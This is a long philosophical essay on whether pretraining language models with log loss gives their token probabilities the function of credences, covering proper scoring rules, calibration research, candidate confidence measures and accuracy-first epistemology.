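# Whether training on proper scoring rules gives a model's probabilities the function of credences

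## The argument from training to credence

Someone may be nearly sure that Paris is in France but only fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers call such degrees of belief credences and represent them by numbers from 0 to 1. A person who says "I'm 70% sure it will rain" is reporting a credence of 0.7 in rain. Language models also compute numbers from 0 to 1, which are the probabilities they assign to every word or piece of a word that might come next in a text. Researchers who test these models often describe such numbers as the model's confidence in its answers, and Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the researchers generally mean this literally.

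Whether a model's probabilities are rightly described as credences depends partly on what they are for. According to one argument, their function comes from how developers train the model, because training penalizes them by the same kind of formula that philosophers use to measure the accuracy of a person's credences.

### Accuracy and scoring rules

A credence is more accurate the higher it is in a true proposition or the lower it is in a false one. The ideal is credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the only fundamental source of a credence's epistemic value, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls veritism. Accuracy-first epistemology is the attempt to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy.

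For example, someone might have credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of each credence as the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for true and 0 for false. Whether or not it rains, the two scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have totalled 0.50 in either case. Any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved on in this way, and accuracy-first epistemologists conclude that rational credences obey those laws.

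The Brier score is one example of a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates forecasts by the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score. Some authors treat a score as a reward and others as a penalty. Here a score is always a penalty, so lower is better.

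A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they have in mind, whereas a badly chosen rule gives them a reason to exaggerate. A proper rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea of proper scoring back at least to 1952, when I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score. Written as a penalty, this score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.105 if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, 2.303 if the probability was 0.1, and infinite if it was 0.

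### Why log loss is strictly proper

The table compares the expected penalties for four possible reports of an event with probability 0.7. The last column uses the absolute difference between report and outcome, a rule that many people would think of first.

| Report | Log loss | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
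| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The entry for log loss at 0.9, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765. Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at the honest report of 0.7. Plain distance is lowest at 1.0, so a forecaster graded that way does best by pretending to be certain. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does. When the honest report is 0.7, reporting 0.9 is as bad as reporting 0.5 under the Brier score but clearly worse under log loss.

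The general proof for a yes-or-no event takes a few lines of calculus. Code the outcome as *a*, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a report *q* the penalty, in the form that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives, is −*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*). If the event has probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, the expected penalty is

L(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

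Differentiating with respect to *q* gives

L′(*q*) = −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

The denominator is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as *q* − *p*. The expected penalty falls until *q* reaches *p* and then rises, so *q* = *p* is the only minimum. When *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, reports of exactly 0 or 1 have an infinite expected penalty. When *p* is 0 or 1, the expected penalty is zero for the honest report and positive for any other.

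The result also holds for any finite number of outcomes, which matters for models that choose among many thousands of possible next words. The extra expected loss from reporting a distribution *q* when the right one is *p* is the sum of *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ) over all outcomes *j*. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The proof holds whatever *p* represents, and the theorem has two different uses. When a weather service grades a forecaster, *p* is the credence the forecaster already has, and reporting it honestly minimizes the expected penalty. When a statistician fits a model to data, *p* is a pattern of frequencies in whatever produced the data, and lowering the penalty moves *q* towards it. Gneiting and Raftery treat both uses. Training a language model is an example of the second, which doesn't require anyone to have had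 a credence beforehand. The theorem identifies the *q* that minimizes the expected penalty, but it cannot show that this *q* is a degree of belief.

### The argument and its rival

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, developers collect a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program scores the prediction by log loss on the token that comes next. In the text "Paris is the capital of France", the loss at the last word is 0.22 if the model gave "France" a probability of 0.8, and 3.00 if it gave 0.05. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the model's adjustable parameters, of which a large model has hundreds of billions, would affect the loss,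 and shifts them all in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the text.

The argument from this training to credence has three premises.

1. Credences are states that aim at accuracy.
2. If a process selects a state for some effect, then producing that effect is the state's function.
3. Training on log loss selects a model's probabilities for accuracy.
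4. Therefore, a trained model's probabilities have the function of credences.

"Function" here means what a thing is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. The three premises are somewhat plausible, but all need work before anyone can rely on them.

The word "aim" in premise 1 is ambiguous. It is a metaphor, since credences do not want anything, and philosophers variously read it as a standard of correctness, a biological function or a goal of the thinker. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) takes the first reading and illustrates it by comparing belief with imagination. If I falsely imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, the falsity is no defect, but it would make a belief defective, even a useful one. Also, even if every credence aims at accuracy, something could aim at accuracy without being a credence. A printed rain forecast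 exists to be accurate, but that does not make the figure on the page anyone's degree of belief. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the stronger claim that the function of a credence consists in accuracy. Even then, it would show only that the model's probabilities have the function of credences, which may not be enough to make them credences.

Premise 2 comes from the philosophy of biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the view that dominates discussion there, on which an item's function is what past selection favoured items of that type for doing. Several philosophers have extended this view from evolution to learning, though rival views tie function to what a part now contributes to its system. Whether adjusting parameters counts as selection, and what it selects, are further questions. Training changes the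 parameters, but the model computes its probabilities afresh on every run, often for texts that were not in the training data. If those probabilities have a function, they presumably inherit it from the mechanism that produces them.

Premise 3 doesn't specify what the accuracy is about. Credences attach to propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, whereas a model's probabilities attach to tokens, as Keeling and Street stress. One can turn a token probability into a probability for a proposition, namely that "France" is the next token of this text. Log loss rewards accuracy about that proposition, but it rewards accuracy about Paris only so far as the text is a reliable guide to the facts.

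At this point the rival conclusion becomes plausible, that the probabilities are good for predicting text and have no further function. Hofweber and colleagues argue for something close to it from premises much like the first two. They say that belief has truth as its standard of correctness, and that the standard for a model's internal states depends on what those states are supposed to do. Pretraining optimizes the fit between the model's probabilities and the text, so, on their view, the states are supposed to fit the text. They apply this even to a model with an internal picture of the world. Such a picture may be largely true, and its truth may help prediction, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would be the one that fulfilled its function. Hofweber and colleagues therefore deny that merely pretrained models generally have beliefs, while allowing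 that later training for truthfulness could make truth the standard for a model's states. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) reaches a related conclusion on statistical grounds, arguing that pretraining estimates a distribution over strings, which matches the probabilities of events only if the text reports events faithfully.

So the two sides can agree about the mathematics and most of the theory of function, but they disagree about how to describe the effect that training selects for.

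### What calibration leaves open

The usual test of a model's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the answers to which a model gives 70% should be correct. Pretrained models often do well on this test. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on questions from four datasets. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models with pretraining alone were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them for calibration in this sense.

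Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for the calibration they found is a good reason not to read too much into it. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% on its favourite answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would then cut the expected log loss on the choice between that answer and all others from 0.696 to 0.673. If the model can easily learn such a correction, it should already have done so in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar point: if simply rescaling a model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not yet reached even a local minimum. Both explanations rely only on training to lower log loss on the data. When the answers in the data are mostly correct, a model that only predicts text will be calibrated about the facts too. Defenders of the argument and of its rival should therefore both expect the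 calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average log loss of 0.611. A colleague who says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and is also calibrated, has a lower loss of 0.325. The first forecaster's number could come from a table of past rainfall, which nobody would say has beliefs about tomorrow.

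Poor calibration is equally weak evidence that a model's probabilities lack the function of credences. An item can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Overconfident people have credences, and the inaccuracy of those credences counts as a fault because they are credences. A badly calibrated model's probabilities might likewise have the function of being accurate but perform it badly. The argument from training concerns what the probabilities are for, and a model's record of performance is at most indirect evidence about that.

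### The order of the checks

Someone judging a particular model should first decide which number they are asking about, since the probability of one token, the total probability of all the wordings of an answer and a percentage that the model writes out can all differ. They should then settle the sense in which credences aim at accuracy, because that determines what the number would have to do. Next, they need to establish whether training gives a network functions, distinguish any such functions from what the developers intended, and ask whether a function could ever make a number a degree of belief in one proposition rather than another. They can then examine whether log loss on the training text selected for truth or for resemblance to that text, whether the number became accurate by matching the world or by bringing the world to match it, and what the later stages of training added or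 removed. Finally, they should look inside the model for anything that uses the number to guide what the system goes on to do, as a person uses a credence.

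## Deciding which of a model's numbers is the candidate

A credence is a credence in some proposition, so choosing a number also means choosing the proposition it is meant to be about. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra", at least five numbers could be taken as its confidence in that answer.

| Number | How to compute it | Proposition it could concern | Did log loss score it in pretraining? |
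|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read it from the model's output at one point in a text | The next token of this text is "Canberra" | Directly |
| Answer probability | Add up the probabilities of all the wordings of the answer | The reply to this question names Canberra | Indirectly, as part of the loss on whole wordings |
| Probability of "yes" | Ask whether Canberra is the capital and read the probability of "yes" | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Directly as a token, indirectly as a verdict on the claim |
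| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is and read what it writes | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Only as text, not as a forecast |
| Internal quantity | Train a small classifier on the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output | Whatever the classifier learned to detect, such as that the answer is correct | Not at all, though training shaped the activations |

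Log loss most directly scored numbers that concern text, and it scored the numbers that most plausibly concern Australia only indirectly or not at all. This is a difficulty for an argument that needs a single number to be both directly scored and about Australia.

### One answer in several wordings

When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a hypothetical pretrained model gives possible replies these probabilities. For simplicity, each city's name is a single token.

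| Wording | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "It's ..." | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "The capital of Australia is ..." | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The other 0.05 goes to everything else. Immediately after the question, the token probability of "Canberra" is 0.40, but the answer probability is 0.78. The token probability also depends on the position. The model begins "The capital of Australia is" with probability 0.20, and after those words the token probability of "Canberra" is 0.18/0.20 = 0.90.

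Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures how much probability an answer loses this way by subtracting the probability of the tested wording from the answer's total probability. By this measure, Canberra loses 0.38 and Sydney loses 0.07.

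Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the total probability across wordings from samples. Some replies are hard to group by meaning. For example, Wagner and Abend ask what the reply "probably heads" should count towards when a model is asked how a coin landed.

Log loss does score the answer probability, but only together with the wording. If the training text continues "It's Canberra", the loss on the whole reply is −ln 0.20 = 1.609, which splits into two parts:

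−ln 0.78 − ln(0.20/0.78) = 0.248 + 1.361.

The first part is the log loss on the answer, and the second is the log loss on the wording given the answer. Most of the penalty here is for wording, but both parts are proper, so the expected total is lowest only when the answer probabilities match the frequencies of answers in the text.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training can get that far only if a model can estimate, before it produces the first token, which answer its reply will end in. It usually can't when it has to reason its way to the answer. When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. So a model's probability for an answer with written reasoning is also a different number from its probability without it.

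### Deriving a credence from "yes"

An answer probability is still about what a reply will contain. Hofweber and colleagues try to get a number for the proposition itself by asking the model about it. Their definition is meant to apply to any language model, but it measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs.

They begin with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that *p*?" This is too low, because a model can also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all assenting replies and call the sum as(*p*). The sum is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. So they also add up the dissenting replies, as ds(*p*), and define the credence as

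cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / [as(*p*) + ds(*p*)].

For instance, a model might give 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other forms of assent, 0.12 to "no", 0.03 to other forms of dissent and 0.25 to everything else. The candidate is 0.50 if it is defined as the probability of "yes", 0.60 if it is the total probability of assent, and 0.80 if it is assent's share of the probability given to assent and dissent together. A shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no" gives 0.81.

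Hofweber and colleagues do not count replies such as "I am certain that *p*" towards a model's credence in *p*. If they did, nobody could check whether the model claims certainty only when its credence is high, as it should. They also accept that a model's credences in *p* and in not-*p* may not add up to 1, which they regard as a failure of the model's rationality rather than an objection to their definition. They limit the definition to "revealed belief" because it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

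Keeling and Street reject the same formula. "Probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so they think it arbitrary to ignore them. Suppose a model gives 0.94 to "probably", 0.05 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no". The formula assigns it a credence of 0.83, based on only the 6% of its probability that goes to "yes" and "no". But anyone who counts "probably" has to decide what degree of belief the word expresses and how to combine that with the word's probability, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do it. Hofweber and colleagues' reason for excluding such words is a good one for anybody testing a model's claims of certainty, but it doesn't show that the ratio of the remaining probabilities is a strength of belief.

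Numbers of this kind also raise an empirical worry. A related method is to ask a model whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true". *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that in many models this probability was close to 1 whether or not the answer was correct.

### Changes of prompt

Keeling and Street also object to the formula because a model can give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Both questions concern the same proposition, so a credence in it should not depend on how the question is worded.

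*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how models' earlier answers steer their later ones, measures the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is the yes-no version of Hofweber and colleagues' credence on another scale. It compares this measure across a survey prompt, a helpful-assistant prompt and a true-or-false version, and across conversations that differ only in whether the model's previous answer was "Yes" or "No". Someone judging a particular model could do the same with a previous question that has no bearing on the claim. If the ratio changes a lot, no single prompt reveals the model's credence.

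The prompt can have a very large effect on token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and averaged the probabilities of its tokens, using the geometric mean so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. This score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. Much of this rise appeared as soon as the prompt asked for only a short answer, presumably because fewer wordings were then competing. A token probability is a forecast of text, so it ought to change when the preceding text does, and this is a problem only if someone treats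 it as a credence about the world.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a model's credence from many outputs instead of identifying it with any one. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 outputs, including probability reports, plain decisions and bets. They fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number between 0 and 1 underlies all 16. For highly capable language models, the number inferred from some outputs predicted the others well. A single stated probability did nearly as well, retaining over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same choice was presented as a bet.

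So dependence on the prompt is a matter of degree, and it was much smaller in the strongest models. That is good evidence that those models' outputs are coherent in the way a believer's would be. It supports the argument from training less, because log loss never scored the hidden number, which comes from Smolin and Wilder's statistical analysis. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

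In one experiment, two models reasoned in writing before stating a probability, and about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. One may therefore need to say whether the credence belongs to the trained network or to a single run of it.

### Stated confidence and internal quantities

Pretraining scores a model's stated confidence only as text, though it seems the most natural candidate because people report credences by saying things like "I'm 90% sure". If a web page about Australia's capital reads "I'm 90% sure it's Sydney", the loss on "90" is lower the more probability the model gave to "90", even though the capital is Canberra. The truth of the claim affects the loss only if developers add a penalty for false claims in post-training. Wagner and Abend nevertheless recommend asking models for explicit probabilities,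 arguing that these address events directly, unlike token probabilities. They may well be right, but then the best number for a user who wants to know about the world is one that pretraining never scored as a forecast.

Putting confidence into words also takes linguistic skill. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave models stories in which, for example, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the clues rule out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, and if they rule out only one, it "may" be there. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Models with 70 or 72 billion were right 80% to 95% of the time. A small model that writes "has to" may simply be bad at using the phrase.

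A probability read from a model's activations is a separate candidate, not a more reliable copy of the confidence the model states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after an answer explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the pattern of activity that predicts whether an answer is correct is almost unrelated to the pattern behind stated confidence.

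### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street object to the "yes" formula as part of a broader argument about researchers who attribute credences to language models. They defend three claims, which concern what these researchers mean, whether such credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. Researchers support these attributions with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure. The attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern matters such as who directed a film. Many researchers also want models to be honest, not just to yield useful figures, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, and Jessica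 describes what may be one in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog. In the post, a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs" readily agrees to say "probability distribution" instead, which is what "beliefs" means in decision theory.

They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that LLMs have credences. By credences they mean mental states that, together with preferences, cause behaviour, and they allow that a computer could have them. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, because developers train models to mimic human language. A more promising argument is that credences best explain certain abilities, such as describing the layout of a simulated place after moving through it by text commands, but statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Classifiers can also use a model's activations to tell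 true statements from false ones with better than chance accuracy. But they could do so even if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and a state that resembles belief need not come in degrees.

Keeling and Street also argue that current measurements may not track LLM credences even if these exist. A model's stated confidence is drawn at random, so the model may write 75% on one occasion and 90% on the next. Repeating the question many times helps, but the frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If "yes" is four times as probable as "no" at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as probable at 0.5 and twice as probable at 2. The share of "yes" among the two is then 0.80, 0.94 or 0.67, with no change to the network. Keeling and Street accept that users have a good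 reason to prefer a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and to draw from all the tokens. But they find no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences.

Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the complaint about random draws, at least for the best models, since one stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other outputs together. But the results do not supply the missing account.

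### Changing the number halfway through

An argument about a model's credences can easily start with one of these numbers and end with another. For example, someone might argue that because pretraining scores a model's probabilities by a strictly proper rule, and this model is 90% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training has selected that 90% for accuracy. But if the model wrote "90%", pretraining never scored that figure as a forecast. If 0.90 is the token probability after "The capital of Australia is", log loss did score it, but as a forecast of the next word, and the answer probability in the example was only 0.78.

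Wagner and Abend find similar mistakes in published research and call them a "category error". Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that developers have rewarded for correct predictions should always predict heads, so its token probability for "heads" should be close to 1. If asked for the chance of heads, it should write "70%". A researcher who treated the token probability as the model's confidence would wrongly conclude that the model is severely overconfident. This explains apparent overconfidence only in models that answer with their best guess. A model that has only been pretrained has learned to match the frequencies in text, so if its answer probabilities are too high, they need another explanation.

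Evidence about the calibration of one number does not carry over to another. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models' answer probabilities were well calibrated, but this is not evidence about the probability a chatbot assigns to "yes". Kim and Kang found that, even with the model and its answers held fixed, changing the prompt could change whether stated confidence or the token score looked better calibrated. This happened in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

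The way to avoid confusing one of a model's numbers with another is to state the number, the prompt and the proposition in every premise. It is then clear that "Log loss scored the probability of 'Canberra' after these words" and "the model wrote that it was 90% sure" need a third premise to connect them.

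## What it means for credences to aim at accuracy

The argument from training starts from the premise that credences aim at accuracy. The wording comes from a debate about outright belief. In 1973, Bernard Williams introduced the slogan that beliefs aim at truth, which later philosophers have interpreted in several ways. Some take "aim" literally, and others treat it as a metaphor. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark that beliefs are "not little archers armed with little bows and arrows". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* surveys the different interpretations.

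Accuracy-first epistemologists add a claim about what makes credences good. The premise that credences aim at accuracy therefore has at least five readings, and a model's number would have to meet a different condition under each.

| Reading | What "credences aim at accuracy" means | What a model's number would need |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Accuracy is the only thing that fundamentally makes a credence good, epistemically speaking | Only to be a number that someone can score |
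| Norm | A credence is correct to the degree that it is accurate | To be subject to a standard of correctness |
| Intention | Whoever has the credence is trying to get the matter right | To belong to something with purposes |
| Function | The system that forms and revises credences has the job of making them accurate | To come from a system with that job |
| Constitution | Having the aim, in one of the other senses, is part of what makes a state a credence | To have the aim, plus whatever else a credence needs |

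Training is most directly relevant to function. A number can meet the condition for value without any training, and we need further argument to infer a norm or an intention from how developers produced the number.

### Accuracy as the only epistemic good

*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) summarizes a book-length defence of the value reading, the veritism of accuracy-first epistemology. Pettigrew uses the Brier score to measure how far someone's credences fall short of the ideal.

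If veritism is right, any other virtue of a credence must derive from accuracy. Its main rival, evidentialism, holds that a credence should match how strongly the person's evidence supports the proposition. Pettigrew tries to derive principles about evidence from accuracy, including the principle that someone with no evidence should be equally confident in every possibility. Given two possibilities, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have a total Brier score of 0.72 if the less favoured one is true, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 never score worse than 0.50. The even split is therefore best for anyone who wants to limit the worst case, but wanting that involves an attitude to risk as well as a concern for accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* mentions Christopher Meacham's worry that some of the decision rules in these derivations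 are not purely about truth, which seems to apply to the rule of limiting the worst case.

The best-known derivation is James Joyce's dominance argument of 1998, which builds on a mathematical result of Bruno de Finetti's. The earlier example, in which credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain beat 0.6 and 0.6 whatever the weather, is a simple case. The same improvement is open to anyone whose credences in a proposition and its negation do not add up to 1. Let *x* be the credence in *p* and *y* the credence in not-*p*. The total score is

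(1 − *x*)² + *y*² if *p* is true, and *x*² + (1 − *y*)² if *p* is false.

Subtracting *d* = (*x* + *y* − 1)/2 from both credences makes them add up to 1 and, as multiplying out shows, lowers the total by 2*d*² in either case. If both credences are 0.6, *d* is 0.1 and the total falls by 0.02.

People whose credences add up to 1 cannot improve on them in this way. If another pair of credences were at least as accurate whether or not *p* is true, its expected penalty, calculated from their current credences, would be no higher than that of the current pair, and strict propriety rules this out. Joyce then adds the rule that it is irrational to choose an option when another would be better whatever happens. So rational credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1.

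The argument depends on the measure of accuracy. Measured by plain distance, credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation have an inaccuracy of 1.0 whether or not the proposition is true, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. With three possibilities, only one of them true, plain distance even favours incoherent credences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, credences of ⅓ in each score 4/3, while credences of 0 in all three score 1. Joyce tried to exclude such measures by requiring that the average of two equally inaccurate sets of credences always be more accurate than either. He reasoned that if one step in some direction doesn't improve accuracy, a second step of the same size shouldn't either. Patrick Maher replied that this reasoning supports only the weaker condition that the average be no less accurate, which plain distance satisfies.

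The form of log loss that developers use for pretraining would not support the argument either, because it depends only on the credence assigned to the outcome that occurred. Someone with credence 1 in rain and credence 1 in no rain would have zero loss whether or not it rained. A language model can't lower its loss this way, because the last step in computing its token probabilities forces them to add up to 1. This is also true of an untrained network with random parameters, so token probabilities add up to 1 because of how engineers designed that step, not because of any training for accuracy. The numbers that researchers derive from token probabilities, such as a model's shares of assent to *p* and to not-*p*, are not guaranteed to add up to 1.

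Joyce's argument also assumes that a credence does not affect whether the proposition is true. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* argues that some ways of keeping accuracy as the aim require giving up the demand that credences obey the laws of probability.

More importantly for the argument from training, Joyce assumes that someone already has credences and then evaluates them. The rule against choosing an option when another is better in every case applies to any choice. Pettigrew illustrates it with a man who prefers to carry an umbrella when it is wet, for comfort, and when it is dry, for elegance. Epistemic utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, replaces the acts in such a decision with the epistemic states a person might be in. The theory takes as given which things are epistemic states. If someone writes 0.6 on a card marked "rain" and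 0.6 on a card marked "no rain", the same arithmetic shows that 0.5 on each would have been more accurate, but the cards have no degrees of belief.

Veritism ranks credences from better to worse by their accuracy, but something can be good in some respect without having that good as its function. Rain, for example, is good for crops, but it does not fall in order to water them. Veritism can therefore be true without supporting the argument from training.

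### Why a lover of truth would use a proper rule

In 2008 Allan Gibbard asked why someone who cares only about truth should measure accuracy by a proper rule. Such a person wants higher credences in truths and lower credences in falsehoods. The plain distance between credence and truth fits that description as well as the Brier score does, since both penalties shrink as the credence approaches the truth. But, as the earlier comparison of scoring rules showed, someone with credence 0.7 who measured accuracy by distance would expect to do better by becoming certain. It seems irrational to want certainty without new evidence, but caring only about truth does not rule it out.

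Gibbard's answer is that credences guide action, and he relies on a theorem of Mark Schervish's to connect action with proper rules. For example, suppose someone will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price *t* that is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1. A person with credence *c* in rain buys the ticket if it costs less than *c*. If it rains, they miss a profit of 1 − *t* whenever the price was above *c*, which averages (1 − *c*)²/2 over all possible prices. If it stays dry, they lose the price of any ticket they bought, which averages *c*²/2. These average losses are half the Brier score.

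So when the chance of rain is 70%, a credence of 0.7 has the lowest average loss, at 10.5 cents, compared with 12.5 cents for a credence of 0.9 and 15 cents for a credence of 1. Weighting the ticket prices differently produces a different proper rule. If each price has a weight of 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], so that very cheap and very expensive tickets count most, the same calculation gives log loss. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right rule for a person depends on the kinds of decisions they expect to face.

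Gabrielle Kerbel, following a suggestion from Sophie Horowitz, gets a similar result from guesses. Someone has to guess either that it will rain or that a coin with a known bias will land heads, and scores a point if the guess is true. If their credence in rain is 0.7, they should guess rain unless the coin's chance of heads is above 70%. Averaging the score over all possible biases again gives a strictly proper rule for scoring the credence.

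On Gibbard's view, a proper rule suits credences because people act on them. In pretraining, developers apply log loss to a model's probabilities whether or not anything acts on them. The probabilities come to match frequencies in the text because log loss is proper, but this does not show that they guide anything in the way a ticket buyer's credence does.

### The ideal credence and the best available one

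If belief aims at truth, a true belief fully achieves its aim. A credence of 0.7 cannot fully achieve the aim of accuracy, because the ideal credence is always 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 can therefore be certain that it falls short, though it may still be the best credence given their information.

Pettigrew has an example in which these two standards favour different credences. Someone knows only that a candidate's chance of winning is between 70% and 90%, but has a credence of 98% that she will win. If the chance is *c*, a credence of *q* has an expected Brier score of *c*(1 − *c*) + (*q* − *c*)². A credence of 90% would have a better (lower) expected score for every chance in the range: 0.250 rather than 0.288 if the chance is 70%, and 0.090 rather than 0.096 if it is 90%. But if the candidate wins, the credence of 98% is more accurate,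 scoring 0.0004 against 0.01.

The difference matters for training because the training program always compares the model's probabilities with the ideal, which is to give probability 1 to the token that comes next, for a loss of zero. Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "the coin landed", followed by "heads" in 70 of them and "tails" in 30, and that nothing earlier in a document helps to predict which. The best general policy is to give "heads" a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.611. A model with enough parameters could instead memorize all 100 documents and get its loss on them close to zero. If it then gave "heads" a probability of 0.99 in every new document of the same kind, its average loss on those would be 1.39.

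So a model can be almost fully accurate about its training text and still forecast other things poorly. When the argument's defenders say that training selects for accuracy, they must mean that it selects for the best expected score given the information in the preceding text. We would use the same standard to judge whether a person's credence is reasonable. Wedgwood's *Epistemic Teleology* makes a corresponding distinction between how correct a belief is and how rational it is.

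### Accuracy as a standard of correctness

Some philosophers, among them Nishi Shah and Gibbard, read the slogan that belief aims at truth as stating a norm: a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this norm to the rules of chess. A player who makes an illegal move breaks a rule of the game, and a person with a false belief likewise fails to meet a standard that applies to the belief, though it is still a belief.

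Wedgwood extends the standard to degrees of confidence, which are more incorrect the less accurate they are. A scoring rule could measure this inaccuracy. Wedgwood suggests assessing a person's whole set of beliefs by a weighted sum, because some propositions matter more than others. Standard log loss on text weights every token equally, whether it is a comma or the name of a capital city. Wedgwood adds that an "aim" in this sense can simply be a fundamental value and need not be an intention or an evolved function.

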